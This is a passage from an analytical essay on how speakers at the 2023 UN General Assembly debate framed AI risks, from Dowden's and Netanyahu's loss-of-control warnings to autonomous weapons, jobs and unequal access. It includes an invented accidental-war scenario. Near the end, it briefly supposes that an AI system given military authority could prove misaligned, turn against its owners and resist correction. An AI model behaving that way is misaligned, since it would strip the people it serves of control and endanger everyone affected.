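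It did not show that experts agreed, though. Many had spent that spring and summer arguing about this. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's warnings by urging people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They said experts had been warning about AI's present risks for many years, and that those risks deserved the attention.

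An editorial in the scientific journal Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, took the same side. It argued that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete to develop it, which attracts investment to tech firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this fear lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Dowden's speech partly fits the first concern, since he combined a warning about superintelligence with a promise that Britain would be "in the vanguard". But he used the warning to argue for more oversight of companies, the opposite of what the editorial predicted.

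Both of Nature's reasons concern the effects of talking about extinction, not whether AI could cause it. The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks rather than speculating about its potential* came closer to that question by calling AI that exceeds humans at every task even more speculative than AI with general abilities. But this is still a point about how little anyone knows, which is a poor basis for ruling out the danger.

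Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied directly to the editorial, arguing that an influential journal should consider the consequences of being wrong and that Nature had not. Governments that prepare for a danger that never comes waste some effort, while ignoring a real one may cause permanent loss. Brauner and Chan (2023), in the TIME essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, rejected the choice between the two kinds of risk and called for discussing present harms as well.

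So there was no scientific consensus in September 2023 on whether AI poses an existential threat, and there was still none two years later, according to Druzin and colleagues. They write that most experts who warn of such a threat do not claim it is likely. This admission carries some weight because Druzin himself signed the extinction statement. The article also cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers, an alarming share but well short of a consensus, believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

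Dowden could have made a stronger case without claiming agreement. He had already told the Assembly that AI would be a tool for both good and ill, and that governments must "insure against the latter". Insuring against a harm does not require agreement that it will happen. Druzin and colleagues develop this idea into a legal argument from the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious harm. The argument easily supports a taskforce and a summit. It is less helpful for deciding on expensive measures, because governments then need at least a rough idea of how likely the danger is.

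Dowden also relied on experts selectively, accepting their warning about extinction but rejecting some experts' request for a pause. This is defensible, since computer scientists know more than ministers about AI but less about what governments can agree on. Still, he did not treat expert opinion as decisive when it conflicted with British policy.

Druzin and colleagues later reported that Dowden "warned" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but he was quoting others. He never said himself that AI might cause human extinction, though he clearly wanted governments to act on the warning.

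### How his warning compares with Netanyahu's

Both men feared that people could lose control of machines, but Dowden said more about how it might happen. Netanyahu mentioned only that the machines would be "self-taught". Dowden described systems that their makers cannot explain, companies that want to build far more capable ones, and a race that discourages anyone from slowing down. Neither explained how a machine would gain power over people.

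Dowden also offered more evidence than Netanyahu, who gave none for his fear of machines in control and conceded that it was "once the stuff of science fiction". Dowden cited what companies said they were building and a statement that researchers had signed. He overstated how much those researchers agreed, but anyone who doubted him could check the statement.

Netanyahu and Dowden were both vague about timing. Netanyahu said that humanity might have a few years to adapt to AI and that machines could "eventually" take control. Dowden asked the Assembly to think how different the world would look in five or ten years, and repeated other people's forecast that superintelligence might be a few years away. Dowden's version is more alarming because it gives a timeframe for the dangerous technology itself, but he did not say whether he believed the forecast.

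Netanyahu and Dowden differed most on what to do. Netanyahu asked the leading nations to act together and, in Digital Watch's transcript, expressed a general hope of avoiding AI's perils by "combining the forces of human and machine intelligence". Dowden had more concrete measures: a scheduled summit, a staffed taskforce, and a proposal that governments meet more than once a year. Neither man asked for a treaty or a binding limit on AI development.

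Dowden did not mention AI-driven war or job losses, both of which Netanyahu had raised. Unlike Netanyahu, he did not rank loss of control above the other risks he listed.

### Whom he spoke for, and what Britain wanted

Dowden spoke in place of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who did not attend. Sunak blamed his schedule, and critics accused him of snubbing the UN. Dowden's lower rank made little difference in this case, because the summit and the Taskforce were already government policy and he was a close ally of Sunak. He credited Sunak with putting AI safety "at the forefront of his ambitions".

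Dowden also used the speech to promote Britain, praising its technology companies, its universities, its investment in generative AI and its part in the Industrial Revolution. *Britain uses UN speech to show that it wants to be a leader* (Peltz, 2023) reported that Britain had "pitched itself to the world" as ready to shape the international response to AI. Britain had left the European Union in 2020 and could no longer help write the AI rules the EU was working on, so a summit gave it another way to influence how AI was regulated. According to LBC, Sunak also wanted Britain to host a centre for AI safety.

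Dowden was probably trying to attract AI companies when he made his boldest claim, that AI could improve or even solve "every single challenge" discussed at the Assembly that week. Those challenges included the Russian invasion of Ukraine, which he had just said Putin could end tomorrow. He also hoped that AI would be "open to everyone" but did not explain how to reconcile this with keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

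Dowden also sent a mixed message about partners. He said the most important action would be international, but he spoke of working with "like-minded allies" and of the need to build testing capacity in "liberal, democratic countries". But Britain had invited China to the summit, over the objections of some Conservative politicians. If the race was as global as he said, an agreement among allies alone would have left out China, one of the main competitors.

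## Which other speakers called AI an existential or uncontrollable danger, and who disagreed?

Several other speakers used words as strong as Netanyahu's or Dowden's, but often meant something milder. Calling AI an existential danger describes how bad the result could be, while warning of a loss of control describes how the harm would happen, and a speaker can claim either without the other. A terrorist could use an AI system under their full control to design a germ that killed everyone, which would make the danger existential. If a bank could not switch off a trading program for a day, it would have lost control without endangering humanity. Some speakers made neither claim and said only that AI was frightening.

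Only one national leader seems to have explicitly told the Assembly that AI is an existential threat, and his examples were cyberattacks and weapons. Robert Abela, the prime minister of Malta, came closest to disagreeing when he complained of headlines about machines taking over.

### Who called AI an existential threat

Secretary-General Guterres was the first to use the word "existential", on the morning of 19 September. He told member states that they faced "a host of existential threats — from the climate crisis to disruptive technologies" (United Nations, *4th plenary meeting*, 2023). He did not name AI in that sentence, but he surely had it in mind, since it was the technology he worried about most in the rest of the speech.

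He gave his most alarming warning later, in a passage on human rights that he delivered in Spanish. He said generative AI held much promise but might lead humanity to cross a Rubicon "and into more danger than we can control". To cross a Rubicon is to take a step that can't be undone, as Julius Caesar did in 49 BC when he led his army across the river of that name and started a civil war.

Guterres said that the danger might be beyond control, which is broader than saying that a machine might be. A flood of convincing fake videos could overwhelm governments even if every program that made them did exactly what its user asked. His next sentences suggest that he meant something like this. He said that many of the dangers of digital technology were "already here", and listed unequal access that worsens inequality, hate speech and conspiracy theories that AI amplifies on social media, and surveillance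 that leads to large-scale human rights abuses. People are responsible for all of these, and he gave no example of a system that resists its makers. Singapore's foreign minister offered another reading three days later, when he quoted the Rubicon line as especially true of war.

The remedies Guterres mentioned don't make clear how dangerous he thought AI was. He said some people wanted a new global body for AI, and he named three existing organisations as possible models. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summarises research for governments. Inspectors would make sense if he feared that a single dangerous system could cause a catastrophe, while a research panel would make sense if he thought governments mainly lacked knowledge. Guterres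 did not choose between the models, but he said the new body could give member states information and expertise, which is closest to what the climate panel does.

Ralph Gonsalves, the prime minister of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, went further than Guterres in the text his diplomats circulated. Gonsalves (2023) grouped AI with climate change and nuclear weapons, and wrote that the risk of human-induced disasters was "far greater today than at any time since the origin of the human species". He asked what governments were doing about "these and other existential threats", and answered that they were not doing much at the global level.

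He almost certainly did not read this passage aloud. It and about twenty others are in square brackets in the circulated text, and none of them appears in the United Nations' *12th plenary meeting* (2023), the verbatim record for 23 September. The brackets probably marked material he could skip to save time. According to the record, when he reached a bracketed list of climate targets, he told the Assembly, apparently improvising, that he did not have to repeat them.

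Even so, Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital on Days 4 and 5 of UNGA78* (2023) reported him as "declaring" that the risks from climate change and AI had reached unprecedented levels. The report was probably based on the circulated text. The passage is still evidence of what his government was willing to publish, but the delegates in the hall don't seem to have heard it.

The written claim is also weaker than it sounds. Nuclear weapons gave people their first means of destroying their own species, so the risk of a human-made catastrophe would be higher now than in the Stone Age even if AI added nothing to it. Gonsalves wrote that science had established the claim "compellingly", but he cited no research, and scientists disagreed about AI's part in the risk.

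Speaking aloud, Gonsalves included "the seemingly uncontrollable chariots of artificial intelligence" in a long list of things that drive insecurity and conflict, between the oppression of women and the threat of pandemics. He may have meant that people had lost control of AI, or that rich countries and companies were developing it too fast for a small state to stop them. The second meaning fits the rest of his speech better, because he argued that the real struggle in the world was over who controls and owns its resources. He said nothing more about AI, and when he used the word "existential" aloud, he was talking about the political and security crisis in Haiti.

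Prince Albert II of Monaco was probably the only national leader who told the Assembly from the rostrum that AI is an existential threat. On 20 September he said this threat had recently become very widespread. He credited AI with "immense potential" for the Sustainable Development Goals but said it also brought "unprecedented risks for peace and security". He compared it to the tongue in the story of Aesop, who served tongue as both the best and the worst of foods.

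Albert's examples were serious but not existential. He said that attackers were already using AI against hospitals and the UN's humanitarian operations, and that the arms industry was using it too. A cyberattack on a hospital can kill patients, and an autonomous weapon can kill many more people, but humanity would survive either. He could have justified the word "existential" by arguing that AI might help set off a nuclear war, but he didn't.

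He also asked whether a machine can decide a matter of life and death, which is a question about what people should delegate to machines. A general who lets a drone choose its targets has deliberately given up a decision and can take it back, at least until the drone fires. In a loss of control, people would be unable to take the decision back even if they wanted to. Albert asked for global rules and ethical norms, which are a sensible response to the problem of delegation. They would do less to address a loss of control, since a system that its makers could not correct would not be following their rules.

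Diplo sorted the speeches differently. Its summary lists Israel, the United Kingdom, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Malta under the heading "Existential threat?" and puts Albert's remarks under peace and security. That placement fits his examples, but a reader who relied on the heading would miss the leader who used the word "existential". The reader would also wrongly think that Malta's prime minister had warned of machines in charge, when he had mentioned the idea to calm people down. Diplo used software to draft the summary and its staff refined it, so the software may have picked out an alarming sentence without the argument around it.

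### Who feared that technology would govern people

President Joe Biden spoke on 19 September, soon after Guterres. He came closest to describing a loss of control when he said that people had to govern the technology, "not the other way around, having it govern us". Fox Business based its headline on this remark, in *President Biden warns UN to 'make sure' AI does not ‘govern us’* (2023). Netanyahu used almost the same reversal three days later, when he spoke of machines that control humans.

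Biden's sentence, however, was about regulation. He said that the United States was working with other leaders to strengthen rules so that AI systems are safe before companies release them, in order to make sure people governed the technology. "Govern" therefore meant "regulate" in the first half of the phrase, and he may have added the second half, about technology governing people, partly because the reversal sounded neat. The second half could also describe an ordinary situation. If a welfare office lets software decide who receives benefits and doesn't allow its staff to overrule it, the software governs the applicants in a real sense, even though the minister could switch it off.

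He also promised to protect citizens from AI's "most profound risk" but did not say what it was. The phrase could refer to extinction or to terrorism. The only misuse he mentioned was oppression, when he said that new technologies should not become its "weapons".

Biden was clearer about policy. He said AI should have to be safe before release, a definite standard close to the one Max Tegmark had proposed to Netanyahu in California the day before, but he did not say who would judge whether a system met it. He also said that he would work with "our competitors" on AI, while Dowden's speech put more weight on like-minded allies. It was unclear whether Biden could get new laws passed. Fox Business noted that he spoke a week after senators had met technology executives in Washington. Elon Musk, who was there, said that almost everyone in the room had raised a hand in favour of regulation, but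 that Congress was "not yet" ready to act as referee.

Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister of Italy, similarly told the Assembly on 20 September that technology had to serve humanity "and not vice versa". She said it was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its effects, and she doubted that they understood the consequences. Progress had improved human abilities in the past, she said, but now it risked replacing them.

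Unlike Biden, she explained how AI would cause harm. Earlier machines took over physical work, which freed people for intellectual and organisational work. AI now threatens to replace the human intellect too, so displaced workers may have nowhere to go. She said the effect on the job market could be "devastating" and that more and more people would "no longer be necessary". Power and wealth would be concentrated in the hands of a few.

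Meloni's argument is one of the better ones in the debate, because a listener can see which step to question. The weakest step is from replacing tasks to replacing people. An accountant whose software prepares the accounts may still advise clients, and cheaper accounting may bring in more of them. Meloni assumed that AI would eventually give the advice too, and for less money. That was possible, but she gave no evidence for it, and the chatbots of 2023 still made too many mistakes to show whether she was right.

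Meloni feared that people would lose power to other people. If a company no longer needs its workers, they can't win higher pay by threatening to strike, and the owners can ignore them. The machines can be perfectly obedient, which makes them more useful to the owners. So Meloni was describing neither extinction nor a loss of control over AI, even though the replacement of human intellect sounds like both.

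Her proposal did not address her fear very well. She called for global rules to keep technology within ethical limits and promoted "algorethics", or ethics for algorithms, which Diplo reported that Italy planned to put on the 2024 G7 agenda. Such rules might stop a bank's software from rejecting loan applicants because of their race, but they would do little to help an accountant replaced by software or to change who owns that software. Taxes, competition law and support for the unemployed would be more relevant, and Netanyahu had discussed two of these with Musk's guests in California.

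### Alarm without an explanation

Hamza Abdi Barre, the prime minister of Somalia, told the Assembly on 23 September that new technologies such as AI posed "new and terrifying threats", some of the strongest language in the debate. He did not name the threats, say who would suffer from them or ask for anything in response, so Diplo filed the remark under overall concerns.

One sentence like this is weak evidence of what a government believes, because a speechwriter can add it quickly and many other speakers had already mentioned AI by the fifth day of the debate. But it does suggest that fear of AI had spread beyond the countries building it. Somalia had an armed insurgency and many urgent things to ask of the UN, so even a passing mention took time that its prime minister could have used for them.

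Iceland's foreign minister, Thórdís Kolbrún Reykfjörd Gylfadóttir, said a little more on the same day. She saw a "very real risk" that AI would become "a tool of destruction rather than creation". Since a tool has a user, she was describing misuse. She thought that avoiding it would take close cooperation between countries.

She then said that states and others could use AI to produce misinformation that sets people against one another, and that nobody should defend this as free speech. Freedom of expression, she argued, belongs to human beings and not to "programmed bots that spread hate, lies and fear". This is a serious legal point, because a government that removes a million automated posts has not silenced a million people, though it may have silenced the person who wrote the program. But misinformation alone is not destruction, and she did not explain how one might lead to the other.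 She could have noted that lies have helped to start wars and massacres.

Barre and Gylfadóttir were also alarmed about AI but, unlike Netanyahu and Dowden, they did not tell the Assembly that machines might escape human control or that humanity might end.

### Malta's case against fear

Robert Abela addressed the Assembly on 22 September, after Netanyahu and before Dowden. He came to AI through mental health, according to the government's text, *Speech by Prime Minister of Malta Robert Abela at the 78th session* (Abela, 2023). He said that the prime minister of a small country hears directly what worries people, and that he heard a "niggling sense of insecurity". People felt that they did not have their hands on the levers that control their futures. He discussed climate change, the economy and mental illness as sources of this feeling, and said that fear of the future was one of the biggest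 causes of mental health worries. He then turned to technology, which he called one of many people's biggest fears.

He accepted that the fear was understandable. In two decades, he said, people had gone from basic mobile phones to smartphones and face recognition. It could often seem that society had lost control and "the technology itself is in charge", and generative AI risked making this seem "truer than ever". He said the press had made matters worse with "lurid media headlines about the 'Machines Taking Over'", which spread fear that AI would take jobs and make human effort obsolete.

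His own view was that AI would have a huge impact on every part of society, and that this could be good if leaders made the right decisions. He said it would not work to turn the clock back or to ignore AI and hope it went away. He wanted leaders to decide now how to use it for the public good, "not fear it as a coming catastrophe". As evidence, he cited six pilot projects in Malta's public services, from healthcare to traffic management. He admitted that a small country could do only so much alone, and called for global action because the technology was changing too fast for countries to work separately.

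Reports of Abela's speech emphasized different parts of what he said about AI. MaltaToday's *Malta calls on Russia to withdraw from Ukraine and rejoin Black Sea* summed up the passage as Abela encouraging the UN's leaders not to fear AI. The UN press office's *Weighing Benefits, Risks of Digital Revolution, Speakers in General Assembly Urge Action* began its account of the day with his call to make AI "a global good" and left out his complaint about the headlines.

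Abela objected to fear as a guide to policy, but he did not deny the risk. He did not say that AI was safe or that machines could never take over. If AI's impact can be positive when leaders choose well, it can presumably be negative when they choose badly. His call for urgent global action would also be strange if he saw no danger.

But he did play it down. Whenever he mentioned a loss of control, he described it as people's impression and never asked whether they might be right. He also conflated two fears by explaining headlines about machines taking over as stories about lost jobs and obsolete workers. His reassurance therefore answered Meloni, who feared those effects on workers, better than it answered Netanyahu, who had just told the same audience that machines could come to control humans.

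Abela called climate change the biggest threat to the planet and "a very real emergency", and warned that rising seas threatened the existence of island countries like his own, so he evidently didn't think that alarm always leads to bad policy. The most likely explanation for his different tone on AI is that he found the warnings of catastrophe less believable, but he gave no reason for thinking so.

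Malta's pilot projects may show that AI shortens hospital queues or reduces traffic, which is a good reason to use it. But none of them used a system far more capable than people, so they cannot show whether people would stay in control of one.

That evening, Dowden answered anyone who called the warnings sensationalist by quoting the experts' statement on extinction. He didn't mention Abela, but his reply exposes a weakness in Abela's earlier remarks, which addressed the headlines without addressing the scientists behind them. Scientists themselves had warned that AI might end in catastrophe, and even a lurid headline can accurately summarize a scientist's opinion.

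Dowden's reply does not address Abela's other point, that fear is a bad guide to decisions. Experts' signatures can show that a danger deserves attention, but not that frightened governments will handle it well. They might ban something useful, or pass a strict-looking law that does nothing about the real problem. Dowden talked about insuring against AI's harms, and people can insure their houses without being afraid of fire. Abela could have accepted the experts' statement and still asked leaders to stay calm. But he proposed no testing of powerful systems and no safeguards in case his optimism turned out to be wrong.

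The two men agreed on most practical matters. Both thought nobody could stop AI and wanted countries to cooperate on it. Dowden was the more optimistic about its benefits. They differed mainly on whether a government should plan for the worst case, and Britain had a taskforce and a summit for that purpose.

Malta's economy may also have influenced Abela. He said that digital technology and open trade had let the country move into industries that small nations could not enter before, and he called protectionism the one overwhelming danger to its economic security. He compared AI with trade and used the same phrase about not turning the clock back for both. A country that has grown rich by adopting new technology early has much to lose from restrictions on AI. This gives Malta a motive for optimism, just as Britain had a motive for presenting itself as the leader on AI safety, though neither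 motive shows which of them was right about the danger.

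## Which speakers feared AI as a weapon of war?

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave the Assembly its clearest explanation of how AI could cause a war nobody wanted. He spoke on 22 September, the same day as Netanyahu, Abela and Dowden. Other speakers feared an arms race or armed criminals, and several asked for international rules on autonomous weapons.

### How AI could start a war by accident

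In his speech, *Building a Future-Proof United Nations and Multilateral System* (Balakrishnan, 2023), he argued that armed forces can deploy and fire AI-enabled weapons almost instantly, which leaves leaders much less time to decide how to respond. On many occasions, he said, humans may not be in the "firing loop" to approve the shot, although they will still be "on the firing line". He argued that these changes make unintended wars, and the escalation of existing ones, more likely.

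A hypothetical crisis, not one of Balakrishnan's own examples, shows how the steps connect. Two rival states, Norland and Sudland, face each other across a strait, and Sudland guards its coast with missile batteries. For years, a Sudland radar operator who saw something suspicious would phone a commander, who would phone the defence minister, and a decision took 20 minutes. Then Norland buys a swarm of AI-guided drones that can cross the strait and destroy the batteries in 90 seconds.

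Nobody can reliably wake a minister, explain the situation and get an order in 90 seconds, so Sudland lets its software fire at anything it classifies as an attack. One night, during an exercise, a navigation fault sends a dozen of Norland's drones over the boundary. Sudland's software classifies them as an attack and fires at the drones and their launch ship, killing 40 sailors. Norland has automated its defences for the same reason, and they fire back at Sudland's batteries. Four minutes after the fault, people have died on both sides and neither leader has made a decision. Under the old arrangement, the drones might have turned back before the minister answered the phone.

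The leaders could still stop there. But each knows only that the other side has killed their people, and each faces an angry public. If Norland's prime minister thinks the next attack will destroy his remaining missiles, he has a reason to use them first.

The argument is weakest where it moves from short decision times to automatic firing. Fast weapons give a government a reason to take people out of the decision, but they don't force it to. Sudland could have hidden its missiles or kept moving them, so that enough would survive a surprise attack for the minister to decide afterwards whether to fire. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines partly for this reason. Protecting missiles this way is expensive, though, and a government that can't afford it may automate instead.

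Balakrishnan did not discuss that AI could also give leaders more time. Software might spot preparations for an attack hours earlier, or tell a faulty drone from a hostile one better than a tired radar operator can. He showed one way AI makes accidental war more likely, but not that this effect outweighs the others.

He said autonomous weapons "without human fingers on the trigger" were already in use. He pointed to the wars then under way but did not name a weapon or a battle.

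### Had AI raised the risk "exponentially"?

Balakrishnan then said that the sense of "mutually assured destruction" had restrained both sides from using nuclear weapons in the Cold War, though there had still been "several close shaves". He said the arrival of AI in conflicts had increased the risks "exponentially".

One of those close shaves supports his concern about removing people from the decision. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If the system had launched missiles automatically, his judgement would have made no difference. Fear of destruction can't restrain software, only the leaders who decide before a crisis whether to automate the launch.

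The word "exponentially" is harder to defend. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. If the yearly chance of an accidental war started at 1 per cent and doubled each year, it would reach 64 per cent after six years and an impossible 128 per cent after seven, so such growth could last only a short time. Showing that it was happening would require repeated estimates of the risk that fit this pattern, and Balakrishnan gave no figures.

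His argument better supports a single large jump in risk. Suppose two rivals have ten tense encounters a year, one in a hundred produces a false alarm, and people catch nine out of ten false alarms before anyone fires. The expected number of accidental clashes is 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If nobody checks the alarms, it is 10 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade. The risk rises tenfold but does not keep multiplying. If better software also halved the number of false alarms, the increase would be fivefold.

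Balakrishnan said AI had already raised the risk, yet he described shorter decision times and the absence of humans from decisions mostly as future developments. He probably meant only that the risk had grown a great deal. That is plausible for a future in which governments automate the decision to fire, but he did not show that it was true in 2023.

He asked for an inclusive global dialogue at the UN to urgently consider oversight of such weapons and precautions against miscalculation. Penny Wong, Australia's foreign minister, described such precautions the same day, though she was talking about ships, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *UNGA Disarmament Index 2023* (2023), a disarmament group's collection of passages from the speeches, quotes her on the "guardrails" that the United States and the Soviet Union built after nearly going to war in 1962. She wanted states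 to open lines of communication at all levels. A direct line might have let Norland explain its navigation fault, but only if Sudland's software had waited for the explanation before acting.

### An arms race, and a technology with two uses

Balakrishnan assumed that states would acquire these weapons. Charles Michel, president of the European Council, where EU national leaders meet, suggested a reason when he spoke for the European Union on 21 September. He compared AI with the "frantic nuclear arms race" of the last century, and in such a race each side builds weapons mainly because it expects the other to. He also said that AI was becoming an arena for geopolitical competition, particularly military competition.

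The comparison may be too optimistic. The Cold War powers could use satellites to count many of each other's missile silos and bombers, which helped them agree on limits. Satellites can't show what software a drone is running, so rivals in AI would find it harder to check that the other side was keeping a promise to stop.

President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine spoke of AI trained for combat. Russia had been waging a full-scale war on his country for 19 months, so the military use of new technology was an immediate concern for him. Diplo lists Ukraine among the countries worried about autonomous weapons or AI-driven wars, but not among those that asked for rules on them. A country fighting a larger invader may fear the enemy's use of such weapons and still want them for its own army.

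Nepal's prime minister, Pushpa Kamal Dahal, said that the "dual use" of AI called for urgent discussion of how to prevent its misuse. A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. Software that steers a delivery drone around trees can also steer an armed one. Dahal wanted multilateral regulation of AI and cyberspace, where he saw a "void" of international governance. Dual use makes such regulation difficult, because banning the software would also stop the deliveries. A weapons treaty avoids part of this problem by restricting what armies may do with the software instead of the software itself.

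### Who wanted a ban, and who wanted less

In his New Agenda for Peace, a set of proposals published that summer, Guterres had urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Speakers at the debate differed in how much of this they asked for.

| Delegation | Speaker | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | Gaston Browne, prime minister | A treaty by 2026 that bans lethal autonomous weapons |
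| Holy See | Archbishop Paul Gallagher, its top diplomat | A moratorium while states negotiate a binding treaty |
| New Zealand | Nanaia Mahuta, foreign minister | International rules and limits |
| Philippines | Enrique Manalo, foreign secretary | Rules, and a regional meeting that December |
| Costa Rica | Arnoldo André, foreign minister | A General Assembly resolution, with Austria and Mexico |
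| Singapore | Vivian Balakrishnan, foreign minister | Talks at the UN on oversight and precautions |

Browne asked for more than any other speaker, and, unusually, he feared criminals more than armies. He said that no Caribbean country makes guns, yet the region's homicide rate was nearly three times the world average because of guns smuggled in, mostly from the United States. He was "even more alarmed" that organised criminals might get autonomous weapons, and described a drone that uses facial recognition to find one person and kill them undetected.

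A treaty between states could help against gangs even though it does not bind them. If Caribbean criminals depend on weapons that foreign factories make legally, a ban on making those weapons would cut off one source of supply. It would do less to stop a gang that fits a shop-bought drone with an explosive and face-recognition software.

The Holy See wanted faster action but was more cautious about the final rules. *Statement by His Excellency Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher* (Gallagher, 2023) called for a moratorium on these weapons until negotiations ended, and for a legally binding instrument "governing" them, a word that leaves room for a treaty permitting some of them. The Holy See went further in a UN disarmament committee on 11 October, where its *Statement at the General Debate of the First Committee* welcomed Guterres's proposal for a ban and called letting machines kill autonomously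 "morally abhorrent".

Gallagher objected on moral grounds, arguing that only human beings can truly judge the ethical impact of their actions and take responsibility for them. On this view, an autonomous weapon would be wrong even if it never hit the wrong target. Balakrishnan was concerned about consequences, and reliable software would remove much of that concern, so someone who accepts only his argument might be satisfied with better testing.

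Gallagher also said that human oversight of weapons must be "adequate, meaningful and consistent". Balakrishnan's point about time shows why those adjectives matter. Suppose Sudland had kept an officer in charge of the batteries and given her five seconds to approve each shot the software recommended. She would have been in the firing loop but would have had no time to find out whether the drones were hostile, so a treaty that only required a human to press the button would not have prevented the clash.

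New Zealand's Mahuta wanted limits on autonomous weapons but only "clear norms" for the responsible use of other new technologies, including AI. She warned of "catastrophic harm" if their development and military use went unchecked. Limits could, for example, allow a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles but forbid a drone that hunts people. Armies have less reason to refuse such limits than a total ban, but more room to argue over which weapons should be allowed.

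Manalo said that the Philippines was working with partners on rules, but he did not say what the rules should forbid. He was more specific about the next step, the meeting of Indo-Pacific countries. He also called for UN partnerships to guarantee that new technologies "are not weaponized". Taken literally, this goes further than Browne's ban, and it is hardly achievable because so much technology has both civilian and military uses. Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, asked only for talks about common rules on generative AI as a weapon.

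Costa Rica's André announced the resolution and linked it to the Belén Communiqué, a declaration on autonomous weapons that Latin American and Caribbean countries had issued that February. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI at UNGA78* credits the plan to Austria, Costa Rica and Mexico, but only Costa Rica seems to have mentioned it in the debate. Reaching Critical Will found nothing about autonomous weapons in Mexico's speech or in the speech by Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg. Within six weeks, however, Austria had put forward the resolution, which passed a first vote by 164 to five with eight abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Counting mentions of AI weapons in the speeches would therefore miss Austria, one of the governments doing most about them.

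Any of the stronger proposals would be hard to verify. The same drone can wait for a human to approve each attack or choose its own targets, and a software update may be enough to switch it between the two. Inspectors who found it in the lawful setting could not be sure it would stay there the next day. A treaty would still have some value, because a ban can discourage companies from selling such weapons and create political consequences for armies that use them. But it would reassure Sudland much less than a treaty on missiles, which Sudland could count.

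### Where weapons and loss of control meet

Fear of AI weapons does not depend on a loss of control, and neither Browne's example nor Sudland's involves misalignment. Browne's drone kills the person its owner chose, which is misuse in Dowden's terms. Sudland's software made a mistake, but it had no goal of its own and did not resist correction, so the clash in the strait is what Dowden calls misadventure.

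The two fears overlap when events move too fast for people to intervene. During the four minutes of the invented crisis, both governments had the authority to switch off their weapons but not the time. They lost control only temporarily, and could have turned the weapons off the next morning. Switching the machines off would no longer work after the loss of control that Netanyahu and Dowden warned about.

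Military competition could also make that lasting kind of loss easier. The arms race Michel described and the shrinking decision times Balakrishnan described suggest that governments could hand machines power over people. Each state gives its software more authority over weapons because its rival has done so, and taking that authority back becomes dangerous while the rival's system is still running. If such a system later proved misaligned, it would already have weapons. Balakrishnan did not take his argument this far, and the extended argument is incomplete without a reason why the system would turn against its owners.

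Netanyahu's warning of "AI-driven wars" mostly belongs with the fear of AI as a weapon. The phrase was vague, but the "mutually assured chaos" he had described in California is close to Balakrishnan's account. He treated self-taught machines controlling humans as a separate danger. Reaching Critical Will labels both dangers "AI weapons", which fits the wars but not the self-taught machines.

Unlike Browne or Gallagher, Netanyahu did not ask for rules on autonomous weapons. Israel had more to lose from such rules than Costa Rica or the Holy See, neither of which has an army. Human Rights Watch lists Israel, China, India, Iran and Türkiye among the states investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons.

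## Which speakers treated AI as a matter of development, inequality and rights?

Many delegations worried that their people might get AI late, or that the powerful might use it against them. Most of these speakers gave the subject only a sentence or two. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, said the most, beginning with something that had just happened to a schoolgirl.

### Getting hold of the technology

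Stanley Kakubo, Zambia's foreign minister, made the most detailed request. Diplo reports that he wanted AI for healthcare and farming. He also asked for investment in digital infrastructure and affordable devices and internet services, particularly in the least developed countries, a UN category that includes Zambia. This basic access matters most, because a farmer can't ask an AI program what is killing her maize without a phone, a signal and money for data. According to the United Nations, Singapore's Vivian Balakrishnan told the Assembly that more than two billion people had no internet access.

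Indonesia's foreign minister, Retno Marsudi, treated access to technology as something rich countries owed. Marsudi (2023), in *Statement by H.E. Retno L.P. Marsudi*, began with global inequality and the Bandung Conference of 1955, where Asian and African states, many of them newly independent, demanded equal treatment. She then said developed countries had a responsibility to provide climate finance, green investment and technology transfer. Technology "should not be exclusive for the selected few", she said, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Indonesia calls for global solidarity and trust in UNGA speech*, and developing countries needed "safe and secure" digital technology, including AI, to grow. Technology transfer usually means that the owner of a design licenses it cheaply or trains foreign engineers to use it. For AI, it could also mean sharing finished models or the expensive chips that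 run them, and Marsudi did not specify which she wanted.

Morocco's ambassador, Omar Hilale, asked for international solidarity in scientific research, including on AI, and for an equal share of technology's benefits. Ethiopia's deputy prime minister, Demeke Mekonnen, said only that states should make sure people use AI responsibly and for humanity's good.

Speakers from some wealthier countries also talked about development. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea called the digital divide a major cause of the economic divide, asked for fair access to AI and promised to help countries with little digital technology. The economic divide also contributes to the digital one, since countries lack computers partly because they are poor. South Korea's offer may well last, because the country sells many phones and memory chips and so has a commercial reason to want more people online.

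President Aleksandar Vučić of Serbia said his country had set up an AI institute to help build a knowledge-based economy. Xavier Espot Zamora, the head of Andorra's government, thought AI could improve living conditions. Diplo records no warning about AI from either man.

Sweden's foreign minister, Tobias Billström, was more guarded. He said AI offered unprecedented possibilities, including faster progress on climate change, health and the Sustainable Development Goals, but also brought challenges for international security and human rights. He did not specify those challenges. Sweden and Rwanda were jointly leading talks on the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology that UN members hoped to adopt in 2024.

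### Power in the hands of a few

Yván Gil, the foreign minister of Venezuela's socialist government, asked for regulation to stop AI and other new technologies from becoming the property of a few people with their own interests. Italy's right-wing prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, had made a similar complaint about concentrated power and wealth three days earlier, and Netanyahu, also on the right, had made one to Elon Musk's guests in California.

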